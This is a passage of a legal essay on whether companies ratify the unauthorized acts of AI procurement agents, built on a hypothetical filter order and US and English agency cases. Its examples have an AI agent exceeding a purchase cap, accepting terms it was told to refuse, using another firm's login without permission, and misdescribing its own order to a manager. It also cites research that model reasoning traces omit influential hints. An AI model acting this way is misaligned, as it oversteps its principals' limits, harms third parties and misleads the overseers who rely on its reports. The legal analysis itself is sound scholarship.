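Finally, § 4.08 can prevent a principal from denying that it ratified. This is a form of estoppel, a rule that holds people to an appearance they created once someone has relied on it. Suppose the company's buyer replies "order confirmed" and the supplier then turns away another customer for the same filters. The company may then be unable to deny that it approved the order. DeMott admits that the line between estoppel and ratification by silence is hard to draw. In principle, ratification depends on what the principal chose, while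 estoppel depends on what the third party reasonably believed and did.

### What ratification changes

Once the company ratifies the order, the contract binds both the company and the supplier from the date the agent placed the order, not the date the company approved it. The supplier can demand $16,000, and the company can demand 800 filters at $20 each, even if the price has since doubled.

Ratification normally also releases the agent from the principal's claim for the breach and restores any right to commission. DeMott thinks this can be unfair to a principal that approves only because refusing would leave it worse off. US law therefore makes an exception for a principal that ratifies to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what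 it can, but this doesn't release the agent. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal ratify while expressly reserving its rights against the agent.

The filter agent earns no commission and can't pay damages, so for AI agents the useful question is whether ratification releases the provider. The rule itself doesn't, because it concerns claims against the agent, and a provider that only supplied software is not obviously anybody's agent. The provider's liability depends mostly on its contract with the deployer, but it will cite the approval as evidence that the deployer suffered no loss. A company that keeps the filters only because its production line would otherwise stop should say so in writing and send the provider a copy.

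### Why late consent has to be specific

Principals can consent in advance in very general terms. "Buy whatever the plant needs" covers hundreds of purchases that nobody has thought of yet. Ratification must be much more precise. DeMott argues that the principal must know all the material facts and identify the conduct it is approving, and that ambiguity counts against ratification. This precision is necessary because approval replaces the consent that was missing when the agent acted, and it can do so only if the principal is making a decision about that specific act.

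Her example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A man injured in a car accident hired an attorney, who settled the claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the check and disappeared. The client applied to the state bar's client protection fund, which paid him $25,000. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the money. The court refused to treat this as ratification without further investigation of the facts, because nothing the client signed had indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement.

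By the same reasoning, a filter company that accepts a $6,000 credit from its AI provider hasn't clearly approved the order. Pressing a button marked "approve all recent activity" would also be weak evidence of approval, since a user can press it without knowing what the activity was.

Juries receive different versions of the rule. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal trials that the court revised in March 2025, requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the agent's acts, with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025) requires that the principal learned all the material facts and then approved. But it lets jurors infer approval from conduct, and in suitable cases from the fact that the principal voluntarily kept the benefits after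 learning what the agent did.

If the filter company reads the full order on Monday, shelves the boxes and starts using the filters, and nobody writes anything about approval, the supplier has a good case under the California instruction. Under the federal wording, the company can argue that it used the filters for convenience and that nobody made a decision. That argument might succeed, but a jury could treat the use itself as the decision.

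The federal instruction also seems to require more knowledge than Ninth Circuit law does. Its comment relies on the previous Restatement and a 1963 decision. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit accepted that a principal can take the risk of not knowing by approving an act despite facts that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but the instruction omits this rule. A supplier suing in federal court should ask the judge to add it and, if state law governs the contract, to use the state's test.

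### Acting for somebody

In the 2018 case, Flemming Kristensen sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act after receiving an unwanted text message advertising loans of up to $5,000. The sender, AC Referral, generated customer leads for Click Media, a marketing company. Click Media dealt with LeadPile, a lead broker that supplied three payday lenders. Kristensen sued the lenders, Click Media and LeadPile, but not AC Referral. He argued that the defendants had ratified the texts by taking the benefits while unreasonably failing to investigate how AC Referral got its leads.

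Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, ruled for all five defendants. She held that the lenders and LeadPile had nothing to ratify. AC Referral had no contract with them, had never communicated with them and hadn't heard of them before the lawsuit, so it could hardly have claimed to act for them. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, and their contract allowed marketing by text. But the contract also required AC Referral to obey the Act, and Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew of any violation during the relevant period or had reason to look for one.

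So benefiting from an act isn't enough to ratify it. This will matter when AI agents hire other agents. Suppose the filter company's software pays an outside research service for price data, and that service uses a subcontractor whose bot breaks into a competitor's website. The filter company benefits from the data. But if the bot's operator worked only for the research service and had never heard of the filter company, Ikuta's reasoning suggests that the filter company can't have ratified the break-in. The procurement agent's own order is a much easier case, because the agent used the company's account and named the company as buyer.

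English law is stricter when an agent doesn't disclose that it is acting for someone else. *Story Case*, a chapter in an old casebook, gives the facts of the leading case. A corn merchant named Roberts was authorized to buy wheat for himself and another firm, Keighley, Maxsted, up to a certain price and by a certain date. He missed the deadline, then bought wheat from Durant at a higher price. Roberts meant the purchase to be joint, but he bought in his own name and didn't tell Durant about the other firm. Keighley, Maxsted approved the deal the next day. When Durant offered delivery, both buyers refused the wheat, and Durant sued Keighley, Maxsted.

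The House of Lords ruled in 1901 that the firm was not liable. The firm had plainly accepted the contract, but it could not ratify it because Roberts had not professed to act for the firm. Lord Shand objected to making a contract depend on "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor", which Roberts could act on or abandon as he pleased (*Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant*).

Unlike the previous edition, the current Restatement lets an undisclosed principal ratify. DeMott traces the change to the idea that an undisclosed principal should be free to choose. Not all states follow the current Restatement. According to the Judicial Council of California, the first thing a plaintiff must prove is still that the agent "purported to act on behalf of" the defendant.

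The same problem arises when an AI shopping agent buys through its provider's general account without naming the user. Its logs may show exactly whom it was buying for. That partly answers Lord Shand's objection, because nobody has to guess at a private intention, but the seller still wasn't told. Durant at least had a contract with Roberts, whom he could sue. If software takes Roberts's place, applying the English rule strictly could leave the seller with no buyer at all. A court would probably avoid that by treating the provider or the user as the buyer from the start.

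### Can software be "another"?

The Restatement defines ratification as the affirmance of a prior act "done by another". An AI agent is not another person, so there is a credible argument that the doctrine doesn't apply to it.

The argument has some support in § 3.05 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), under which "any person" may ordinarily receive the power to affect someone else's legal relations. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, ruling in Amazon's suit against Perplexity in August 2026, called AI a tool, not a person, and treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon's computers. On this view, the filter order was the company's own act, so there is nothing to ratify.

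*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes one scholar's call to amend agency law so that computer programs count as agents, a change that would be unnecessary if they already did. *AI Agents are not ready* accepts that AI agents have the features that agency law developed to handle, such as open-ended tasks and the power to act on the world, but finds the analogy hard to sustain.

Practicing lawyers mostly assume that ratification will apply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists it among the doctrines relevant to AI agents. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) says ratification could bind companies to contracts their agents negotiate. Neither addresses the word "another".

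A better argument for this position than custom is that ratification has never required an existing agency relationship. It can apply to a stranger who claimed to represent the principal but owed the principal nothing and had agreed to nothing. Only the principal's consent counts. If a company reads an order, understands it and decides to keep it, all the elements that depend on human judgment are present, whether a clerk or a program placed the order.

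The comparison is weaker on information. A principal usually learns the facts from an agent who has a duty to report them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, identifies unequal information as one of the main problems of using AI agents, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that, as a result, it is difficult to establish what an AI agent knows or ought to know. An approval based on the agent's own summary is less reliable if that summary is wrong or incomplete.

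Sometimes a person, such as the AI's provider, can serve as the "other". Frankfurt Kurnit discusses *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers that used them. Workday is a legal person and can be an agent. The filter company could likewise ratify the acts of a provider that runs a purchasing service for it.

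When the company has made an informed choice to keep the goods, it seldom matters which view is right, because a court that rejected ratification could still find that the company had accepted the supplier's terms by its own conduct. The disagreement matters when the company kept the goods without knowing about the indemnity. Its approval is then not binding under the rules of ratification, but if the software is a tool, the order and its terms may bind the company whether or not anybody read them. Deployers who call their software "just a tool" may therefore lose a useful defense. The view that ratification does not apply to software fits the Restatement's words better, but courts have good reason to borrow ratification's requirement of informed consent for terms that no human on either side considered.

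### Approving a wrong

In the United States, principals can ratify wrongs as well as contracts. DeMott thinks the doctrine matters most in American practice when it is applied to wrongs, since injured third parties often use it to hold an employer liable. Ratification can also expose the employer to punitive damages for what an employee did. In most of the other legal systems she compares, ratification is mainly about contracts, though English law is an exception.

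*Dempsey v. Chambers* (1891) shows that someone who ratifies an unauthorized act can also be liable for harm caused in carrying it out. Dempsey had ordered coal from Chambers. A man named McCullock, who didn't work for Chambers, took it on himself to deliver the coal and carelessly broke a plate-glass window. The trial court found that Chambers had ratified the delivery. Holmes, writing for a majority of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, held Chambers liable for the window, even though Chambers hadn't approved the breakage or benefited from it.

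Holmes reasoned that Chambers had approved McCullock's role, not just the arrival of the coal. That approval made McCullock Chambers's servant from the beginning, and a master is liable for a servant's carelessness on the job even if he doesn't approve of it. Holmes wrote that "if we were contriving a new code to-day, we might hesitate" to adopt this rule, but he concluded that the precedents left little choice. He also observed that the earliest English cases of liability by ratification involved people who kept property that someone else had wrongfully taken.

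In *Dempsey*, Chambers had to pay for a wrong he had not specifically approved, but in the text-message case, Click Media was not liable because it didn't know about the wrong. The results probably differ because the plaintiffs relied on different grounds for liability. McCullock became Chambers's servant, and liability for servants doesn't depend on knowledge of each act. On appeal, Kristensen argued only that Click Media had ratified the texts themselves, so he had to show what it knew about them.

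The *Dempsey* route adds little where a company has already put an AI agent to work, because no one needs a later approval to show that the agent was doing the company's business. It could matter if the company never deployed the agent. Suppose an employee breaks company policy by using a personal AI agent to handle a customer's files, and the agent deletes some. If the company then adopts the finished work and bills for it, the customer could argue that the company also took on responsibility for the deletion.

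Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm from conduct it ratified if the conduct was a tort by the agent or would have been a tort had the principal done it. The second alternative suits software well because it depends on whether the company would have been liable if its own staff had done the same thing, so nobody has to decide whether a program can commit a tort.

California loosens the test when the wrongdoer is an employee. The Judicial Council of California warns judges to modify the ordinary jury instruction in those cases, because the employee need not have claimed to act for the employer, and failing to dismiss the employee may be evidence of ratification. If a court compared an AI agent to an employee, a plaintiff might argue that leaving the agent switched on after a known incident was a kind of approval. The comparison is inexact, because keeping an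 agent in service while fixing the fault could be a sensible response.

### The filters, four ways

Now suppose the supplier knew about the 500-unit cap, so the company isn't already bound to buy 800 units. Suppose also that the company knows everything by Monday evening.

If the company keeps 500 filters and sends back 300, it has not ratified 500. An order for 800 is a single transaction, and § 4.07 doesn't allow the company to ratify only part of it. The supplier may have offered $20 only because of the quantity. In effect, the company is making a new offer to buy 500, which the supplier can accept or refuse. The result would be different if the agent had placed two orders, one for 500 and one for 300. The first would have been within its authority, and the company could reject the second.

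Other legal systems are more willing to divide a deal. Patel explains that under sections 227 and 228 of the Indian Contract Act, the outcome depends on whether the unauthorized part can be separated from the rest. Identical filters at a fixed unit price look separable, at least if the price didn't depend on the total quantity. Dutch law may require a third party to accept partial ratification to limit its losses. DeMott points out that the third party must then seek the remainder from the agent, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with.

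If the company keeps all 800, it owes $16,000, but keeping them doesn't authorize the agent to buy 800 next time. Repeated approval can, however. DeMott notes that a pattern of past acquiescence may create actual or apparent authority for similar dealings in future. A supplier that has seen the company pay for three oversized orders can reasonably conclude that the company no longer takes the cap seriously. A company that wants to keep both this order and the cap should tell the supplier, when it accepts the order, that the cap still applies.

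If the indemnity clause is part of the same contract as the filter purchase, the company can't keep the filters and ratify the contract without the clause. The Judicial Council of California quotes a 1965 decision that a principal "cannot split an agency transaction" to take the benefits without the burdens. This rule is harsh when the clause is worth far more than the filters, but the company can avoid the clause by returning the filters or negotiating a new contract without it.

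The answer would change if the company paid the filter invoice without knowing about the indemnity. *What Amounts To Ratification*, from an old contracts treatise, describes a corporation whose representative promised an employee both wages and house rent without authority. The corporation paid the wages without knowing about the rent, so the payment did not ratify the promise to pay rent. The company could likewise argue that paying the invoice did not ratify the indemnity. Once it learned of the clause, however, it would have to accept or reject the whole contract and could not keep the bargain without the indemnity.

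The forbidden login is the hardest part, because keeping a purchase is not obviously the same as approving how the agent found the price. If the login only let the agent look up a price the supplier offers to every customer, the access didn't affect what the supplier agreed to. The company can then keep the filters, object to the access and change the password, and nothing in the contract contradicts the objection.

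Now suppose $20 is the price for registered distributors, everyone else pays $26, and the login belonged to a distributor. By using the login, the agent represented that the buyer qualified for the discount. Here the company can't approve the purchase and disown the method. According to a comment to § 4.07 that DeMott quotes, ratifying a contract binds the principal to "the legal consequences of the representations that induced assent to it". The supplier could try to cancel the sale or recover the $4,800 difference, and the company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody there had told the agent to pose as a distributor.

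The distributor, by contrast, is not a party to the filter contract, and its complaint is about the intrusion into its account. Under the rule in *Authorization By Ratification*, another old treatise chapter, ratifying an act that involves a tort also ratifies the tort. That rule seems too broad for a case with two victims and two distinct acts. Buying filters does not itself wrong the distributor, and the text-message case shows that taking the proceeds doesn't automatically approve the means. The distributor's argument is much stronger if the company knew on Monday that the low price came from the stolen access and kept the order for that reason. The company would then have chosen to profit from the intrusion, which is close to the early cases Holmes described.

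Even so, approving the access on Monday may not satisfy every requirement of a computer-access law. Holmes took it as settled that someone who agrees to a trespass done in their name and for their benefit counts as having ordered it. But a statute may require knowledge or intent at the moment of access, and it is much less clear that later approval can create either. If employees use the login again on Tuesday, the distributor doesn't need to rely on ratification for that access, because it is the company's own act.

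A company that wants the filters but objects to how the agent got the price would be safer making a new contract than ratifying the order with objections. It can tell the supplier how the agent got the price and offer to buy the filters at whatever price the supplier would have charged without the login. This would cost up to $4,800 more if the discount was never meant for the company. The company could then treat the agent's original order, including the indemnity, as something it never approved, provided the supplier agrees in writing that the new contract replaces the old one.

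## How much must the principal have known?

No one person at the filter company knows what the agent did, although the company's staff and records together hold all the relevant facts. On Monday a warehouse clerk who has never heard of the 500-unit cap counts 800 filters and signs for them. The purchasing manager set the cap but doesn't know that the delivery has arrived. The indemnity clause is on the fourth page of an order confirmation in a shared mailbox, and the only record of the portal login is a line in the agent's log.

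Section 4.06 of the Restatement protects a principal in that position only if they were unaware that they were missing facts. A principal who knows that facts are missing and goes ahead anyway takes the risk of whatever they failed to learn. If the manager tells a colleague, "I haven't read the terms, but we need the filters, so keep them," the company will have trouble objecting to the terms later.

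Principals seldom say that they are choosing to go ahead in ignorance, so courts have to infer it. An official comment to § 4.06 lets a jury find that a principal made this choice if the principal knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, and ratified without investigating. Those facts are evidence of the choice. They don't turn carelessness into knowledge, although the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

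### Carelessness and choice

In *Combs v. Scott* (1866), a man who had agreed to find army recruits sued for payment under a contract that the defendants' agent had allegedly made without authority. The trial judge told the jury that ratification would bind the defendants even if they misunderstood the facts, so long as the misunderstanding came from their own failure to ask. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected that instruction. It reasoned that nobody has to ratify anything, so a principal has no duty to inquire and is not negligent for failing to do so. Anyone who wants to rely on a ratification must make sure the principal has the facts, which a party to the deal can easily supply.

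The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897) shows how far this can protect a principal who has kept the benefit. Martin sent a man named Clary to buy out Hickman's interest in a house for $75 and the release of a $145 debt. The jury found that Clary also promised that Martin would pay a $147 note Hickman owed to someone else. Martin took the house and soon sold it. He first heard of the promise about eighteen months after the deal, and refused to honor it. The court held that he had not ratified the promise, because by the time he learned of it he could no longer return the house. A company that has installed its filters before anyone discovers the indemnity can make the same argument.

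A principal has a harder time claiming it didn't know about a clause if the clause was in its own mailbox. In *Monitor Mutual Fire Insurance v. Buffum*, a Massachusetts case from 1874, a man accepted insurance policies that stated an obligation someone else had taken on for him. The court refused to let him plead that he had never read them. In *Coolidge v. Smith* (1880), a woman had known for more than two years that someone had conveyed property to her, and she could have read the deed at any time. That was enough for a judge to find that she had ratified the conveyance.

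These cases are fairly consistent with *Martin* once the documents are compared. The document Hickman signed stated that he had received payment in full, so Martin could not have learned of the note by reading it. Buffum, by contrast, held policies that set out his obligation. An indemnity printed on the supplier's order confirmation is therefore riskier for the filter company than one shown only to the software on a portal page.

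Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, argues that contract law routinely binds people with limited awareness. Courts hold consumers to terms they never read, and a party who proceeds knowing that their knowledge is incomplete can't later claim mistake. This supports suppliers, but many of Barnes's examples involve people who outwardly agreed to something themselves, whereas when an agent exceeds its mandate, the dispute is over whether the principal agreed. Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, is closer to the suppliers' position, arguing that ratification attributes the agent's assent to the principal and doesn't depend on the principal's personal assent. But Harris still requires the principal to know the material facts.

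### Audits, complaints and a student loan

The main modern case on wilful ignorance is the Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019). Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying a student loan, and five debt-collection companies began calling her. She said that from 2009 they called every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had not given in connection with the loan. Collectors may search for a debtor's other phone numbers, a practice called skip tracing, and may use automatic dialers to call numbers the debtor supplied. But the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally forbids them to autodial a cell phone number found by skip tracing, because the debtor hasn't consented.

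United Student Aid Funds (USA Funds) owned the loan but had no contract with the collectors, because its servicer, Navient, had hired them. Unlike the sender of the text messages in *Kristensen*, these collectors told borrowers who owned the loan and took payments on the owner's behalf. The court thought a jury could find that they had claimed to act for USA Funds. The remaining question was what USA Funds knew.

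Two of the three judges found enough evidence of actual knowledge for a trial. USA Funds knew that collectors commonly used both techniques. Its audits from 2000, 2009 and 2010 had recorded calls to numbers that borrowers hadn't agreed to, and it knew of lawsuits over the calls. It recommended corrective action, but Navient kept using the same collectors and USA Funds kept accepting the money. The majority noted that USA Funds had directed Navient to fire collectors for poor performance, but not for making unlawful calls.

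The majority also held that a jury could find wilful ignorance if it didn't find actual knowledge. The audits should have prompted further investigation. USA Funds had set no operating standards for the collectors, did not monitor their skip tracing, and passed every complaint to Navient. The majority took this as a sign that USA Funds had arranged the business to avoid finding out.

Judge Bybee dissented. Skip tracing was lawful, and federal regulations required it for these loans. One audit had noted a call to "an incorrect phone number", which might have been just a wrong number. The audits did not show that the collectors had used an autodialer to call a number they found by skip tracing. When USA Funds found a problem, it told Navient and asked for a correction, which Bybee considered the opposite of approval. He thought the majority had in effect imposed strict liability, though he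 added that he was "not naive about what is going on here".

Bybee has the better argument on actual knowledge, because knowing that an industry often breaks a rule is different from knowing that one's own collectors have broken it. The majority is more persuasive on wilful ignorance, since USA Funds had found improper calls in several audits and kept accepting money from the same collectors. But the majority quotes a rule about a principal who is *aware* that it lacks the facts, then relies mainly on what USA Funds *should* have looked into. If courts stop requiring that awareness, little remains of the principle in *Combs* that a principal has no duty to inquire.

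The decision sent the case back for further proceedings without finding USA Funds liable. In May 2019, the panel refused a rehearing in an order published as *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019). Bybee would have granted one, but no active judge asked for a full-court vote. The same order amended the opinion to distinguish federal common law, which governed the case, from California agency law. A state court deciding who pays for filters can therefore treat *Henderson* as persuasive but needn't follow it.

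Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* warned that companies outsourcing parts of their business would need much stronger oversight of those third parties. The same advice seems to apply to a company that outsources its purchasing to software.

### Twelve thousand orders in a weekend

Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, apply ratification to AI agents on a much larger scale in their 2026 paper *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*. According to AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect courts to apply doctrines designed for other purposes to disputes over AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results.

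In a case Hoffman summarizes, a company gives a procurement agent broad authority. Over a weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers, and because of a configuration error it accepts an indemnity clause in the suppliers' favor. On Monday, the company accepts goods and pays invoices as usual. In Hoffman's view, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act has ratified all of it, including terms she never saw. If she says she didn't know, the suppliers can answer that she was willfully blind.

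Whether ratification matters depends on what the configuration error was. Suppose someone set the agent to "accept supplier terms" when they meant to select "reject". A human buyer who received that instruction in a memo would reasonably follow it, so the agent arguably had actual authority and the suppliers don't need ratification. Ratification matters if the company had told the agent never to accept indemnities and a fault stopped the agent from applying that rule.

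In that version, the company knows on Monday that its agent has made a large number of contracts and that no human has read them. Hoffman's argument works if that is enough. But every large business knows that its employees sign contracts nobody in management has read, so if general awareness of unread terms amounted to wilful blindness, hardly any company could rely on § 4.06. The comment on warning signs requires something more specific, such as an error message about the missing rule, a supplier's letter that mentions the indemnity, or a similar incident the month before. The volume itself might be a warning if the agent normally places 300 orders over a weekend.

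Hoffman's conclusion therefore overstates the existing rule, at least for the first Monday. *Henderson* is the best authority for it, but in that case USA Funds had audit findings spread over a decade and knew of lawsuits. A company whose agent exceeded its authority over one weekend, with no earlier warning, looks more like Martin, who had no reason to suspect that Clary had promised anything extra.

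But the company shouldn't rely too heavily on the number of orders as an excuse. Reading all 12,000 at two minutes each would take one person 400 hours, or ten working weeks, but a configuration error tends to repeat. If the clause appeared in every contract, anyone who read one would find it. Even if it appeared in only 5% of them, a random sample of 60, which would take two hours to read, would include at least one example about 95% of the time. A court may have little sympathy for a company that could have found the problem that quickly and didn't, although under *Combs* that failure shows only carelessness.

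The company's knowledge will also change during the week. Suppose a lawyer reads the clause on Wednesday, when the company has used the goods from 3,000 orders and the other 9,000 are undelivered or still in boxes. Under *Martin*, the company did not approve the indemnity by using the goods from the first 3,000 orders. If it then uses the rest without objecting, it does so knowing about the clause. The company would also have difficulty claiming that the lawyer had learned about only one contract, because anyone who knows that a machine made an error once has good reason to check whether it made the same error elsewhere.

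Consumer Finance Monitor expects class actions over errors that software repeats across thousands of transactions. The suppliers could easily litigate the question of what the company knew together, because the lawyer's Wednesday email would be evidence in all their cases. The company would try to separate the cases by asking which suppliers had sent it a document containing the clause, when it arrived, and whether the goods could still be returned.

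### Does the company know what is in the log?

An AI agent's log may record every fact the company needed on Monday. No court seems to have decided whether a company legally knows what its AI agent's log records, and older rules support different answers.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about pensions in *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). A former participant in Intel's retirement plans had three years to sue after gaining "actual knowledge" of an alleged breach. Intel had sent him the relevant disclosures, but he hadn't read them or couldn't recall doing so. All nine justices agreed that he did not necessarily have actual knowledge of their contents (SCOTUSblog's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma*). The Court wrote that a person unaware of a fact doesn't have actual knowledge of it, "however close at hand the fact might be" (quoted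 in Shearman's *US Supreme Court Holds Plaintiffs Need Actual Knowledge*).

The Court was interpreting a pension statute, so its decision doesn't govern ratification. But the comments to § 4.06 use the same phrase, and there is no apparent reason to treat an unread purchasing log as better evidence of knowledge than an unread disclosure. The Court also left open the usual ways of proving knowledge, which according to Miller & Chevalier include circumstantial evidence and evidence of wilful blindness. A deployer's record of who opened the log is therefore almost as important as the log itself. If the purchasing manager viewed the order page for six minutes on Monday, a jury can reasonably infer that she saw the quantity.

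The exception in *Combs* is less favorable to deployers. The court did not require the defendants to question other people, but it did not allow a principal to purposely ignore information "within his own possession and control". A company's log fits that description. The supplier would still have to show that the company avoided the log on purpose, which would be difficult if the company collected millions of entries and looked at them only when something broke. It would be easier if the software had displayed a warning that the order exceeded the cap and an employee had dismissed it.

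The Uniform Commercial Code sets a more demanding standard for sales of goods. Under the version published by the New York State Senate, information an organization receives counts for a transaction once it reaches the person conducting that transaction, or once it would have reached them if the organization had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information and following them reasonably well. Under this test, the filter company can't rely on the fact that the clerk counted 800 while the manager remembered 500 if an ordinary comparison of deliveries with purchase limits would have revealed the discrepancy.

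Ratification is a doctrine of agency law, so a court would have to borrow this standard from the Code and decide who counts as the "individual conducting that transaction" when software placed the order. The obvious candidate is the person who decides on Monday what to do with the filters.

### Knowledge that reaches the principal through an agent

The doctrine of imputation seems to solve the supplier's problem. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, the law generally charges a principal with notice of what an agent knows, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The procurement agent "knew" that it had ordered 800 filters and accepted an indemnity, so by analogy the company would be charged with notice of both.

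An agent who exceeds its authority almost always knows what it did. If ratification law automatically treated that knowledge as the principal's, almost every principal would be treated as knowing the material facts from the start, and § 4.06 would protect almost no one. *Martin* shows that courts don't reason this way. The jury found that Clary made the promise, so he knew about it, but the court considered only when Martin found out.

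What other employees know, however, may count as the company's knowledge. In *Bockhorst*, where a computer reinstated a car-insurance policy, the insurer lost partly because its claims staff knew about the accident. The annotated Georgia Code (2020) summarizes a 1949 decision with the opposite result. An agent had reinstated a lapsed policy without authority. Because the insurer didn't know the facts, it did not ratify the reinstatement by keeping the premiums. So if the filter company's compliance officer reads about the portal login on Monday, the supplier has a reasonable argument that the company knows, even if the purchasing manager doesn't.

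Many companies will have a second AI system check the first. If that system flags the login on a dashboard nobody opens, no person has learned of the login, and calling the software an agent to impute its "knowledge" to the company would raise the problem with § 5.03 again. The unread alert still helps the distributor whose account the agent used, because it shows that the company had a warning and a simple way to read it.

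### What the agent did and why

Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, distinguishes two kinds of record that are often called logs. A provenance record shows what the agent was asked and permitted to do, which tools it used and what it agreed to, with times and signatures. Hoffman considers the problem of producing these records close to solved. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted, and he doubts that one exists for most current models. He cites Anthropic's 2025 research, which found that when planted hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, its written reasoning mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

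For ratification, the provenance record usually matters more than the agent's reasons. The manager needs to know that the agent ordered 800 filters, accepted an indemnity and used somebody else's login. She can approve or reject all of that without knowing why the agent did it. The reasons could matter if she is deciding whether the agent made one mistake or something is wrong with every order it placed that week.

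An agent's stated reasons cause more trouble when the principal relies on them instead of the record. A busy manager may ask the agent what it bought and approve the purchase based on its answer. As Hoffman points out, a model asked to explain a decision writes a new answer rather than retrieving a memory, and that answer may differ the next day. If the agent wrongly answers "500 filters on standard terms", the manager has approved a purchase it didn't make.

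A 1938 New Hampshire Supreme Court decision suggests that misunderstanding a contract can protect a principal who approves it. Directors voted to ratify a contract after a Mr. Mauran, who had handled it for them, described it as an option. The court allowed evidence of what he had told them because it helped show what they knew when they voted. They knew neither the contract's text nor its legal meaning, and the court held that their silence didn't prevent them from denying that they had ratified it. In a dispute over an AI agent's order, the supplier's best reply is that a manager who has the order confirmation on her desk but asks a chatbot to describe it has chosen to act without knowing the facts. That reply is stronger if she knows that the software's summaries are often wrong.

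An agent's explanation can be good evidence of what the manager believed even if it misdescribes the model's reasoning. If the agent displayed "I used a distributor's login to obtain this price" and she read it before keeping the filters, she had been told about the login. Hoffman's draft contract clause would exclude prompts and reasoning traces as evidence of what a contract means, but admit them in a dispute over whether the agent acted within its authority.

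### What a click can prove

Deployers often rely on an "approve" button to settle these questions. A click proves only that somebody using a particular account pressed the button at a particular time. To prove more, the supplier needs to know what was on the screen. If the screen said "800 filters, $16,000, approve?", the click is good evidence that the company accepted the quantity and the price, but very weak evidence that it knew about the indemnity or the login. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers that a checkbox or voice prompt isn't enough, and that the record must establish what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions.

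A principal who approves an action before the agent takes it gives the agent actual authority, and can do so in broad terms without knowing the details. Approval afterwards can only ratify the action, so the principal can raise its ignorance of the facts as a defense. Suppose the manager presses "approve" on a screen that reads "Complete purchase on supplier's terms?" without opening the terms. If she does this before the order, the agent can reasonably take it as permission to accept at least the usual terms. If she does it on Monday, after the order, the company can argue that she didn't know about the indemnity, though she could see from the wording that there were terms she hadn't read.

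Deployers will be tempted to obtain as many approvals as possible in advance, and users may cooperate. Participants in Yan's experiment mostly left decisions to prompts that appear during the work. But if a system asks constantly, each click is weaker evidence that the user thought about the question.

Records of how long someone spent on a screen can help either side. If the manager approved a 40-page contract three seconds after it appeared, she can't have read it, so the supplier will fail to prove actual knowledge of the clause. But such a quick approval also suggests that she knew she hadn't read it. The supplier would then rely on the rule that a principal who knowingly goes ahead without the facts takes the risk. The company would reply that she trusted the summary at the top of the page and didn't realize it omitted anything important. A court would need to see the actual screen to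 decide between them.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that failing to use a chance to correct an error also supports ratification. Under UETA, a customer may be able to reverse certain mistaken transactions, and a contract can't remove that right. The paper reasons that a customer who has the chance to correct the mistake but chooses not to has arguably adopted the transaction. That reasoning works for a user who sees "800 filters" next to an "undo" button and leaves the order alone. It is weaker if the screen only says "order placed", because the user may not have noticed the error and so can't have chosen to leave it uncorrected.

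### Does the rule reward not looking?

If only actual knowledge counted, a company that didn't check its agent's orders would be better off than one that did. Suppose two companies use the same procurement agent, and it accepts an unauthorized indemnity clause for each of them. The first company reads a sample of its orders, finds the clause, and has to return the goods or negotiate. The second reads nothing, uses the goods, and pleads ignorance when a supplier relies on the clause six months later. AI agents make this problem worse because a company no longer needs to employ a buyer who might read the terms and mention them to someone.

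*Henderson* shows that even a company that does look can have a perverse incentive, since a cautious lawyer might conclude from the case that it is safer not to audit. USA Funds' own audits were the main evidence against it, and Bybee objected that the majority had used the company's compliance efforts to show that it approved of the violations. The majority, however, contrasted USA Funds with manufacturers in an earlier case who had received complaints about their retailers' calls, investigated, and ended their contracts with the offenders. A company puts itself at risk when it discovers a problem and keeps taking the money, but an audit followed by a real correction is good evidence that it did not approve.

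A company's ignorance of an order defeats only ratification. If the order was already the company's own act under UETA, or the agent had apparent authority, the company may owe the full price whether or not anyone knew. A deliberate decision not to know can also leave evidence. The American Law Institute's § 8.06, on consent to an agent's conflicts of interest, excuses the agent from disclosing facts that the principal has indicated it doesn't wish to know. By analogy, a manager who turns off every purchase notification below $20,000 has indicated much the same thing, and would struggle to complain later that nobody mentioned a $16,000 order.

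California law gives principals a reason to investigate an agent's action even after approving it. *Section 2314 Ratification rescinded* of the California Civil Code allows a principal to rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. A company can use this right only once it discovers what it missed, so it may lose the chance to rescind if it doesn't investigate. The provision doesn't help suppliers much, though, because it makes their contracts less certain.

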